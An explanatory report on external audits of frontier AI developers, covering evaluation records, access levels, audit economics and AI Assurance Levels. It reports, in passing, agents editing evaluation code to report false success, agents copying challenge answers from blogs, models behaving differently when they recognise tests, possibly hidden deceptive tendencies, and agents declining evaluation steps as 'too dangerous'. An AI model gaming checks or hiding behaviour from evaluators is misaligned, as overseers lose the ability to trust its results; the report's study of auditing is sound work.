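# External audits of AI developers whose internal evaluation records are hard to inspect

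## What is an external audit of an AI developer, and what records would it inspect?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. A developer might check whether a new model can break into computer networks or give useful help with a biological weapon. It then summarises the results in a system card, which it publishes with the model to describe the tests, risks and safeguards. A reader may learn that the model scored 30% on some test and that the company judged the risk acceptable. Details of how companies arrive at such scores can be scant, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

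In an external audit, an independent third party examines an AI developer's safety claims and practices, using information the public does not have, and gives outsiders a conclusion they can rely on. Much of that information is in the developer's evaluation records, which include test transcripts, scores, settings, model versions, failed runs, and the decisions that followed.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

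An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. For example, the developer or an outside party might give a model 50 hacking tasks and count how many it solves. Verification checks whether a claim is true, such as the claim that the model solved 30% of those tasks.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An audit provides assurance, which is justified confidence, based on checked evidence, that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Without a standard, an auditor would not have much to check at a company that claims little. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security and its internal use of unreleased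 models. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

An outside evaluator who runs private tests on a model for a week does useful work, but it is not yet an audit, because the evaluator may learn a lot about the model but almost nothing about whether the developer's own tests were sound.

An internal audit serves the company's board, whereas an external audit serves people outside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to company information. It remains internal audit even if the company hires an outside firm to do the work, because the board is still the client. An external auditor has to negotiate for access, usually under a one-off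 contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The internal auditor therefore tends to see more, but the public tends to have more reason to believe the external auditor. Gomez and colleagues found that outside work at AI developers has mostly covered narrow technical questions, with little evidence that it covers governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

### One test and the records it leaves

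Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could carry out network intrusions without human help. Under its safety policy, a model that solves at least half of a set of intrusion tasks needs stronger safeguards before release. The system card reports that the model solved 30% of them. This example is invented, but evaluators have met most of the problems below in real tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments, follows roughly the same order and lists the records that evaluators should keep. It is meant for simpler automated tests, but it says its practices also apply to many tests of AI agents (systems that use tools and act over many steps).

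An evaluation begins with a threat model, a written account of who might misuse the model and what abilities they would need from it. Evaluators should decide what they are measuring, and why, before they run any tests. Without a dated document, an outsider cannot rule out that the developer set the 50% threshold after seeing the 30% score, or judge whether the tasks fit the threat. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which players hunt for a hidden string of text. These exercises may measure real offensive skill or puzzle-solving.

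The auditor would next inspect the full list of tasks, where they came from, and which ones the team used to tune its set-up. The International Network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score, and it counts failure to separate them among the most common and consequential mistakes. The score will be too high if the team tuned on the reported tasks or the model's training data included the answers, and too low if the tasks are far too hard. In a safety test, a score that is too low is usually the worse error, because a low score clears the model for release.

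The developer then picks a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. If the team tested a version from March and released one from May, the 30% applies to a model that nobody is using. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, tries to assess snapshots as close as possible to the configuration the public will get. A version trained to refuse hacking requests will score low on hacking tests even if it is able to hack, so auditors may also ask for a version with few safeguards.

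Prompts and tools can change the result just as much. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected documented cases of misleading agent scores. In some of the tests they reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. If the developer tried twelve set-ups but saved the settings of only one, an auditor could not tell whether that one was the strongest or the weakest.

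Suppose a developer gives a model ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, and 150 of the 500 runs succeed. The average success rate is 30%. A common alternative measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 30% chance of success, pass@k would be 1 − 0.7^k, which is 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten. If the model instead solved the same 15 tasks every time and never solved the other 35, pass@10 would be 30%. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who can keep trying, and an auditor can tell which case is true only from a record of each attempt. That record should also include the cap on computation. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which cybersecurity agents kept improving as their budgets grew by orders of magnitude.

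Each run leaves a transcript of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, often with its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it acts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, ran 40 professional-level hacking tasks ten times each and got an unexpectedly low score. They read the low-scoring transcripts and found several in which the agent declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or stopped halfway, so the scoring had treated unwillingness as inability. Scores can also be too high. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs and were credited with solving them without doing any hacking.

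Grading canLintroduce mistakes, whether a script or another AI model does it. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, an overly strict marking rule caused a 17% underestimate of a different model. To catch such errors, an auditor needs the grader's inputs, its rubric and each of its decisions as well as the final marks.

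Discarding runs can also decide the outcome of an evaluation. Evaluators have good reasons to drop some runs, and Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete ones before their analysis. In the invented test, suppose that 100 of the 350 failures were refusals and another 100 happened because a tool was missing. If every run counts, the score is 150 out of 500, or 30%. If those 200 runs are left out, it is 150 out of 300, or 50%, which reaches the threshold for stronger safeguards. Both figures are accurate. The evaluators should fix the fault and run those attempts again, but a reader who sees only "30%" can't tell that there was any question about which runs to count.

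Finally, staff write a memo that argues from the results to a conclusion about risk, and someone decides to release the model. In the memo, 30% rather than 50% becomes the official figure, so its earlier drafts matter. The decision leaves approval emails, escalation threads, decision logs and board minutes, all of which Brundage and colleagues list as things a company could show an auditor. Without these decision records, an auditor would not see, for instance, that a committee approved the release before the results came in, or that it asked for a different calculation after seeing them.

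### Why the records are hard to inspect

The simplest reason the records are hard to inspect is that the developer withholds them. It may have good reasons, since details of how a model could assist with a chemical or biological weapon might help someone build one, and test methods may be commercially valuable. It may also be hiding an awkward result, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. Confidentiality agreements and secure reading rooms can deal with this, because the records exist and the only problem is deciding who may see them.

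An auditor cannot inspect records that nobody made. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, reports that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. A team working towards a launch date may save the final scores and little else. An auditor can rerun the test if the checkpoint still exists, but cannot recover the settings that the team tried and abandoned.

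Other records are so numerous or so technical that access alone is of little use. The hacking test that Dubois and colleagues ran allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) for each of 400 runs, or up to one billion in total. They say that reading every transcript in a large set is impractical, but simple searches can miss relevant material. Their search for refusals, using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", missed some because models phrase refusals in different ways.

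Records may also have been altered. A staff member could edit a log or delete a run. The model under test could in effect falsify records too. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that modified evaluation code so that it reported success whatever the agents had done. Altered records are a problem for auditors because they can look complete. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the related difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and process.

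Public opacity is how little an outsider can learn from what the developer publishes, and auditor opacity is how little an auditor can learn with the agreed access. Withholding records from the public increases public opacity but doesn't necessarily increase auditor opacity, because a company could publish one paragraph and still open its servers to an auditor. A developer could also publish a system card of several hundred pages and give its auditor very little to work with. Missing, unreadable or altered records are as much a problem for an auditor with access as for the public.

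Too little time can limit an audit just as restricted access can. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, but that SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

### Who does outside assessment, and what it is for

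Outside assessors are mainly non-profits, commercial firms and government bodies. The non-profits include SecureBio, Transluce and METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own. Among the commercial firms, Irregular assesses offensive cyber abilities, and the consultancy Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, their testing before release has found safety problems that developers then fixed.

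None of the private assessors is fully independent of the companies. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its tools. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with non-public models and free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

These organisations do several kinds of assessment for developers, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions. Confirmation, the nearest to an audit, means checking the developer's own work. The Forum divides it into three methods that need different records. Replication repeats the test, which requires a near-identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rubric. It often exposes coding errors or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. Methodology review examines whether the test measures what the developer claims.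 It needs the design documents, but it cannot catch a fault that appears only when the test runs. Holistic review follows the argument from the results to the release decision. It can expose bad reasoning, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none, but it relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they actually work.

The Forum uses "robustness" to mean testing the same safety claims by other methods, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. This may require only a representative copy of the model and existing documentation, so it can go ahead even where the developer's records are poor. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, such as biologists to help design a test. It may well improve the test, but it does not give outsiders an independent check on the result.

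Industry and advocates of auditing disagree about how much access auditors should have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues define an audit as including deep access to non-public information. In the invented intrusion test, the minimum might well be the model, the prompts and either the 300 runs or the 500. Whether the published 30% held up would depend largely on which set of runs the auditor received.

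## Why might an audit be worth more, or less, when records are opaque?

An audit tends to be worth more when records are hard for the public to inspect, because it has more to reveal, but less when they are hard for the auditor to inspect, because it is less likely to find anything. A short calculation shows how the two effects compare, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates for any real model or company.

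### The value of an audit

Suppose a developer will release a model unless an auditor finds a problem. There is a chance p that the model has a serious flaw the developer has not reported. Releasing a flawed model causes a loss L. If the developer learns of the flaw in time, it delays the release and repairs the model, at a cost C.

When a flaw exists, the auditor finds it with probability d. The developer then pays C instead of causing L, which saves L − C. If the auditor misses the flaw, the loss is the same as it would have been without an audit. When the model is sound, the auditor raises a false alarm with probability f, and the developer pays C for nothing. The audit costs K whatever happens. The value of the audit is therefore:

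V = p·d·(L − C) − (1 − p)·f·C − K

Let L be 100, C be 30, K be 1 and f be 5%. The units could be millions of dollars. A real audit's cost would depend on how deep the auditors' access went.

The first company publishes its evaluation records, and outside researchers have used them to catch most of the serious problems, so p is only 5%. The auditor finds 80% of the flaws that remain, which saves 2.8 on average. Subtracting 1.4 for false alarms and 1 for the audit itself leaves a net benefit of about 0.4.

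The second company publishes very little but opens its servers to the auditor, so p is 20% and d is still 80%. The audit saves 11.2, and subtracting 2.2 for false alarms and fees leaves a value of 9.0. The third company also publishes very little and gives the auditor little more, so p stays at 20% but d falls to 10%. The audit then saves only 1.4, and subtracting the same 2.2 gives a value of −0.8.

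| Evaluation records | p | d | V | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 5% | 80% | 0.4 | 1% |
| Closed to the public, open to the auditor | 20% | 80% | 9.0 | 5% |
| Closed to both | 20% | 10% | −0.8 | 19% |

The last column can be worked out from 1,000 hypothetical models like the second company's, of which 200 have a flaw. The auditor misses 40 of the flawed models and correctly clears 760 of the 800 sound ones. That makes 800 clean reports, of which 40 (5%) are wrong. At the third company, the auditor misses 180 flawed models, so 180 of 940 clean reports (19%) are wrong. A clean report there barely lowers a reader's initial 20% estimate that the model is flawed.

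Alarms are also less informative at the third company, where only 20 out of 60 are correct, compared with 160 out of 200 at the second. After an alarm at the third company, the chance of a flaw is one in three, so the expected loss from releasing the model is 33, barely more than the loss of 30 from delaying it.

With these numbers, an audit of the secretive company is worth its cost if the auditor can find about 16% of flaws. At the company with open records, the auditor has to find about 69%, because so few flaws are left to find. Detection at the secretive company could fall from 80% to about 18% before its audit became less valuable than the one at the open company. Moderate limits on the auditor's access would therefore reduce the value of the secretive company's audit considerably, but it would still be worth more than the open company's.

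However, limits on access can reduce d quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a deficiency in any control it inspects. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Over three yearly audits, it rises to 68.6% if the auditor draws a new sample each time. If the company withholds the same 12 controls every year, the chance can never exceed 40%. Similarly, the auditor at the third company could be as skilled as the one at the second and still find only 10% of flaws, because it saw one-eighth of the relevant records.

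### Costly state verification

Economists have long argued that private information makes auditing valuable. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered a firm that raises money for a project. Only the firm knows how much the project earned, unless someone pays for an audit. The investor cannot just ask for a share of the earnings, because the firm would report whatever figure let it pay the least.

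The best contract in Townsend's basic model looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed amount and isn't audited unless its earnings fall below some threshold. In that case, the firm declares that it can't pay in full, an audit reveals its true earnings, and the investor accepts less. How often audits happen depends on their cost. In an insurance version of the model, where the cost is a fraction of each payout, audits would take place every time if they were free. As the cost approaches the whole payout, both the audits and the insurance disappear.

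The model captures the first effect of opacity, since there would be no reason to pay for an audit if both sides could see the earnings. It leaves out the second because Townsend assumes that an audit reveals the truth "without error", which in the formula means that d is 100% and f is zero. The firm in the model can influence whether an audit happens but not what the auditor sees, whereas an AI developer that negotiates access can influence both.

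In Townsend's model, audits target reports of poor earnings because those reports save the firm money. An AI developer usually benefits from reporting that its AI system is safe. By the same logic, an auditor should spend more time on reassuring results, such as the 30% score in the invented intrusion test, than on problems the developer has admitted.

Townsend then showed that random audits can do better than a fixed rule. Auditing every report of low earnings deters lying more than necessary. The investor can save money by skipping some of those audits, while "the threat of verification induces honesty". The saving depends on each audit being good enough to expose a lie.

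### When silence is bad news

Outsiders might not need an audit if they could work out what a developer was hiding. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or make a vague claim, but may not lie. If there were three apples, the seller would gain by saying "at least three", so a sensible buyer takes silence to mean that the box is empty. A seller with six apples doesn't want the buyer to think there are only three, and so says six. The same reasoning applies up to 100, so every seller ends up disclosing the truth.

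In AI, this would mean that a developer with good test results always published them, and that readers assumed the worst of any developer that did not. An audit of a developer that published nothing would add little, because everyone would already know its model was dangerous.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. The result depends on the demanding condition that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", since a buyer who cannot tell that something is missing has no reason to be suspicious. He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium (a stable outcome) in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones.

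Suppose the developer tried twelve set-ups for the intrusion test and published only the one that scored 30%. A reader who knows there were twelve should assume the other eleven scored 30% or higher, because the developer would have preferred to publish a lower score. Readers can't draw that conclusion if they don't know about the other eleven, so an auditor could help by confirming how many set-ups the developer tried, even if the results stayed private.

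Grossman warned that his result fails when disclosure is costly, as it often is for AI developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal weak safeguards, and that publishing how much computing power a company gives its internal models could prompt competitors to race. Readers would therefore sometimes be wrong to treat a developer's silence as a sign of a bad result.

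The developer may also be silent because it doesn't know the answer. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people avoided information that would have made a selfish choice harder to justify. A company could likewise skip a test because a bad result would force it to delay a release. An auditor could then infer little from its silence about how dangerous the model is, and would have to run the missing test as well as ask for records.

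Publishing more doesn't always solve the problem. Grossman argued that broad disclosure laws can lead sellers to release so much irrelevant material that buyers no longer learn much about quality. A developer that chooses its own tests has a further advantage, even if it must publish every result. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report everything it finds.

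Suppose the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor could choose an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge would convict all 60, although nobody had lied or withheld anything. The judge would get 70 cases right, the same number as by acquitting everyone without an investigation. Similarly, a developer could publish the full results of a badly chosen safety test and leave the public no better informed than before. An auditor who can only check the published results against the records would not fix this, so it matters whether auditors can choose their own tests.

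Omissions from an audit report are just as hard to interpret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses limits on redaction similar to those proposed by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. A developer could redact trade secrets, security details, privileged legal material and other parties' confidential information, but could not remove a finding just because it looked bad. If that rule were enforced, readers could treat an omission as fairly neutral, but few have had that protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave all 12 companies it rated a zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

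### Deterrence

An audit can also reduce flaws before it begins. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company complies with a rule only if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting penalty and loss. Suppose thorough testing would cost a developer 5 and exposure for skipping it would cost 20. If the auditor would detect the omission 80% of the time, the expected cost of skipping is 16, so testing is cheaper. If the detection rate is only 10%, the expected cost falls to 2, and skipping is cheaper unless exposure would cost more than 50.

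Higher penalties may not make up for weak detection. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses a result from inspection games, which are models of an inspector and someone who may break the rules. When the penalty rises, the inspector can deter violations with fewer inspections and so carries out fewer, which leaves the violation rate unchanged. That rate depends on what the inspector gains and loses by inspecting, and an auditor who rarely finds existing flaws has little reason to keep looking. Researchers have debated whether the result holds when the game repeats or has more players.

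Judging an audit only by what it finds misses its deterrent effect. Suppose the second company expects a competent audit and fixes half of its serious flaws in advance, so that p falls from 20% to 10%. The formula now gives a value of about 3 instead of 9, because there is less for the auditor to find. But the fixes also reduce the expected loss by 10, so the audit's full benefit is about 13, minus whatever the developer spent on them. Evidence on whether companies respond this way has to come mainly from other industries.

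*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that companies may submit many borderline or bad models if they know how often such models pass an audit. If an auditor catches 80% of flawed models and its mistakes are independent, a developer that submits three flawed versions has a 49% chance of getting at least one through. A stricter test would help, but it can also keep out good models. In one of the paper's examples, entering the market costs 15% of the reward for approval, so even compliant companies have no reason to apply if good models pass less than 15% of the time.

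An audit can keep some of its deterrent effect if the developer doesn't know how thorough it will be. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether a company has removed people's data from a trained AI system, where the company decides how much to remove without knowing how intensive the audit will be. A frontier AI developer that has negotiated the terms of access knows far more about what the auditor can find. It might still behave well if it wrongly believed that a weak auditor was strong, but a developer that chose the restrictions itself is unlikely to make that mistake.

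### False reassurance

The third company's audit does more harm if people think it was thorough. Suppose a hospital would gain 10 from using the company's model but lose 100 if the model had a serious flaw. It should use the model only if the chance of a flaw is below 10%, so at 20% it would not use the model.

Now the auditor issues a clean report. If the hospital knows d is 10%, it lowers its estimate to 19% and still doesn't use the model. If it assumes d is 80%, it lowers its estimate to 5% and uses the model. Averaged over clean reports and alarms, the audit makes the hospital 8.6 worse off. The formula gives only −0.8 because it assumes the developer would have released the model anyway and leaves out customers who change their plans after reading the report.

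A poor audit can lend credibility to an inadequate system, a problem that several writers on AI auditing call "audit washing". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) warns of this in its study of audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence. It also cites research on New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit can comply without fully assessing bias. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes powerful organisations using audits to look accountable without being so. Audits can also mislead when nobody acts in bad faith. *Auditing of AI* (2024) notes that safety audits in other fields can turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely.

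A reader who knew the auditor's detection rate could avoid the mistake. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues are less precise than a tested detection rate, but the hospital could at least learn from them that a clean report at the third company means much less than one at the second.

### Assumptions that would reverse the result

The three cases rest on a simple model, and changing some of its assumptions would change the conclusion. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that abstract models of AI testing are likely to omit important features of the real world, and that practitioners may take them at face value.

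The most important assumption is that secretive companies have more unreported flaws. If a company kept its records private only for security, and was as careful as the company with open records, p would stay at 5%. The audit would still be worth 0.4 if the auditor had full access, and −2.1 if d fell to 10%. Opacity could then lower the audit's value but not raise it.

The size of the loss matters too. The third company's audit has a negative value when L is 100, but breaks even when L is 140. If L were 1,000, the audit would be worth about 17 even though it missed nine flaws in ten. This is a good argument for auditing catastrophic risks even with poor access, provided that nobody takes too much comfort from a clean report. Better access would still be very valuable, because the second company's audit would be worth about 153 at the same L.

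The formula also assumes that the developer would release the model without an audit. With L at 100 and C at 30, a developer that cared about the full loss would delay anyway once p exceeded 30%. An audit could still help by clearing sound models for release, but less often as p rose. With a detection rate of 80%, the audit's value peaks at about 15 when p is 30% and falls to about 6 when p is 50%. Extreme public opacity can therefore make an audit less valuable if it leads everyone to believe that the model is too risky to release.

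However, developers may not bear the full loss, so they may release models they would otherwise hold back. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full benefit of its investment. The analysis covers everyday errors such as unqualified advice and excludes catastrophic risks, so it only indirectly supports the assumption that a developer would release a dangerous model.

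False alarms could also change the comparison. At the company with open records, the audit loses its value once f exceeds about 6%, while at the second company f would have to exceed 42%. But an auditor with incomplete records may mistake a missing file for a failed test, so auditor opacity could raise f as well as lower d. If the developer ignores the auditor's findings, the audit prevents nothing and its direct value is −K.

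Nobody outside the company knows p or d, and the results of past audits may not reveal them. The auditor raises an alarm about 9% of the time in the first case and 6% of the time in the third. A long run of mostly clean reports could therefore come from careful developers and good auditors, or from careless developers and auditors who could see very little. One way to tell these apart is to plant known flaws in a model or its records and count how many the auditor finds.

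## What can an auditor conclude at each level of access?

The less an auditor can see, the more its conclusion depends on the developer's word. Access to the model ranges from reading its answers to examining its inner workings, and access to the company ranges from reading a few private documents to interviewing the staff who approved the release.

### Access to the model

With black-box access, the auditor sends the model inputs and reads the outputs, much as a customer would. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the model's internals, such as logits (the scores the model gives to each possible next token) or activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers the model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie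 and Farrell, 2025) adds a "de facto white-box" level, at which the auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy the weights.

People draw the boundaries between access levels in different places. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, counts logits as grey-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues include them in a package they call black-box. An audit report is therefore much more useful if it lists what the auditor could do.

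*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that recent audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access, and argues that auditors could scrutinise a model far more closely if they saw its internals. This access would let them attack the model's safeguards more effectively, study how it produces its outputs, and fine-tune it (train it a little further). The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results. It concludes that auditors should disclose their access and methods, since readers can't interpret the results without them.

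A black-box auditor searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards largely by trial and error. An auditor with access to gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, can calculate which changes are most likely to work. A failed search is therefore better evidence that the safeguards are strong if the auditor used gradients. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also test whether it is able to hack even if it normally refuses, because a little extra training can remove the refusals.

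Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They accept that it has found real risks, and that auditors can use it to probe safeguards or try a model on unfamiliar data. But they argue that a model's behaviour varies across settings, and no outside tester can try them all. Internal access might reveal a harmful ability, or a hidden trigger planted in training, even if the auditor never tests the conditions that would expose it.

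The main new evidence since 2024 is that models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would give a black-box auditor a clean result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, lists the minimum access evaluators need to deal with this: the model's raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with weaker safeguards, its tools and its activations. It also proposes a parity rule, under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

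Apollo Research carries out such evaluations, so it would benefit from its own proposal, but the parity rule is fairly modest because it requires only the equivalent of something the developer has already built. Current practice often falls short of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the same problem for Apollo Research, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

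### Documents, staff and training history

An auditor with complete access to a model's weights still could not learn from them who approved its release. Gomez and colleagues sort the company information that internal auditors need into four kinds, and an external auditor would need the same four. In the invented intrusion test, structural information, such as safety policies and organisation charts, would include the rule that a score of 50% triggers stronger safeguards. Procedural information would cover how the company designed its release checks. Operational information would include staff interviews and incident records, which might show that a manager asked for the score to be recalculated. Technical information would include the logs of all 500 runs. Gomez and colleagues note that technical information improves the audit but creates the greatest security risk.

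Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use interviews to learn how staff make decisions in practice, who writes the key documents and what incentives those writers face. An auditor who finds out that the safety team needed the product team to approve its risk memo would read the memo differently.

Auditors could also examine how training shaped the model. Apollo Research argued for this in a July 2026 essay, summarised in MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of recent work. Outside testers usually see only the final checkpoint. Apollo expects that a tendency to deceive could appear partway through training and no longer be visible by the end, either because the model has learned to hide it or because training has suppressed its outward signs.

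The essay proposes three levels of access. At the shallowest, auditors would test earlier checkpoints. At the next, they would also examine the training data, the tasks the model practised on and its attempts at them. At the deepest, they would review what the developer did whenever it noticed a warning sign. For example, a developer might see alarming reasoning in a model's chain of thought and retrain the model on more reassuring examples. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it ten times may produce a model that has learned to write reassuring text, and only the training history would show how that happened.

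Some evidence suggests that earlier checkpoints are informative. According to MINT, Apollo Research tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late one did so 87% of the time. Because this is a rise in a single scenario, it supports examining training history more than it supports the proposal's specific concern that a tendency could appear and then vanish.

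### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into their four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
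| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year |
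| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Full access for independent teams; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical intrusion test claims that its model passed because it solved 30% of the tasks, below the 50% threshold.

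An AAL-1 auditor might spend three weeks running its own private intrusion tasks on several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off. If the model solved about a third of them, the auditor could report that it found no evidence that the model can reliably break into networks. That is useful, partly because the developer did not choose the tasks. But the auditor would be relying on the developer's account of how it calculated its 30% figure. The auditor might also miss an ability that appears only with better tools or more attempts.

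At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's tests and compare the results with the logs. It would have a good chance of finding the 200 refusals and tool failures, and the score would be 50% if these were excluded. It would also read the release checklist and interview the people who chose between the two figures. It could compare statistical signatures of the models' outputs to check that the version it tested was the one customers were using. It would still assume that the sampled records were typical and that nobody was trying to deceive it.

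An AAL-3 auditor could also look at every other model. It might find that engineers had spent a month using an internal version that had better tools and solved 60% of the tasks. The claim about the released model would still be true, but readers would understand it differently. The auditor would follow major decisions as they happened and use records of computing power to look for large undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

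At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that the company might forge the logs. Several independent teams would inspect facilities without warning, check hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues compare this approach with the verification of arms control treaties and think any US–China agreement on AI safety might need it. The auditor could be very confident that the 30% score was genuine, but would still have to judge whether 50 intrusion tasks are a good measure of what an attacker could do.

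### Limited and reasonable assurance

The idea of graded assurance comes from ordinary auditing, which distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance. In a limited-assurance review of a company's accounts, the accountant mainly asks questions and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts were wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests records and controls directly and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all important respects. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because the auditor can still miss a carefully hidden fraud.

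AAL-1 resembles limited assurance. In the sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor reports finding no evidence of a particular danger. They acknowledge that some standards in other fields wouldn't count such work as an audit. Their sample conclusion for AAL-2 is positive: the auditor reproduces the company's tests and confirms that the company followed its release rule. However, it covers only one release, while an opinion on a company's accounts covers the whole company for a year. A reader who hears that an AI developer has "passed an audit" could easily imagine the kind of assurance given for company accounts when the auditor had given only limited assurance.

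Financial auditors can also qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, if a client prevents them from getting the evidence they need. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a developer could get a better report by handing over less evidence.

### What the levels cost and when they might be ready

The cost estimates are loose, as Brundage and colleagues say, but the costs are small compared with the losses in the illustrative calculation about the secretive company, if its units are millions of dollars. That company's model had a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and catching one saved $70 million, so each additional 10 percentage points of detection was worth $1.4 million. Replacing a $500,000 audit with a $4 million one would pay for itself if it raised the detection rate by 25 points and produced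 no more false alarms.

Readiness may be a bigger obstacle than money. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

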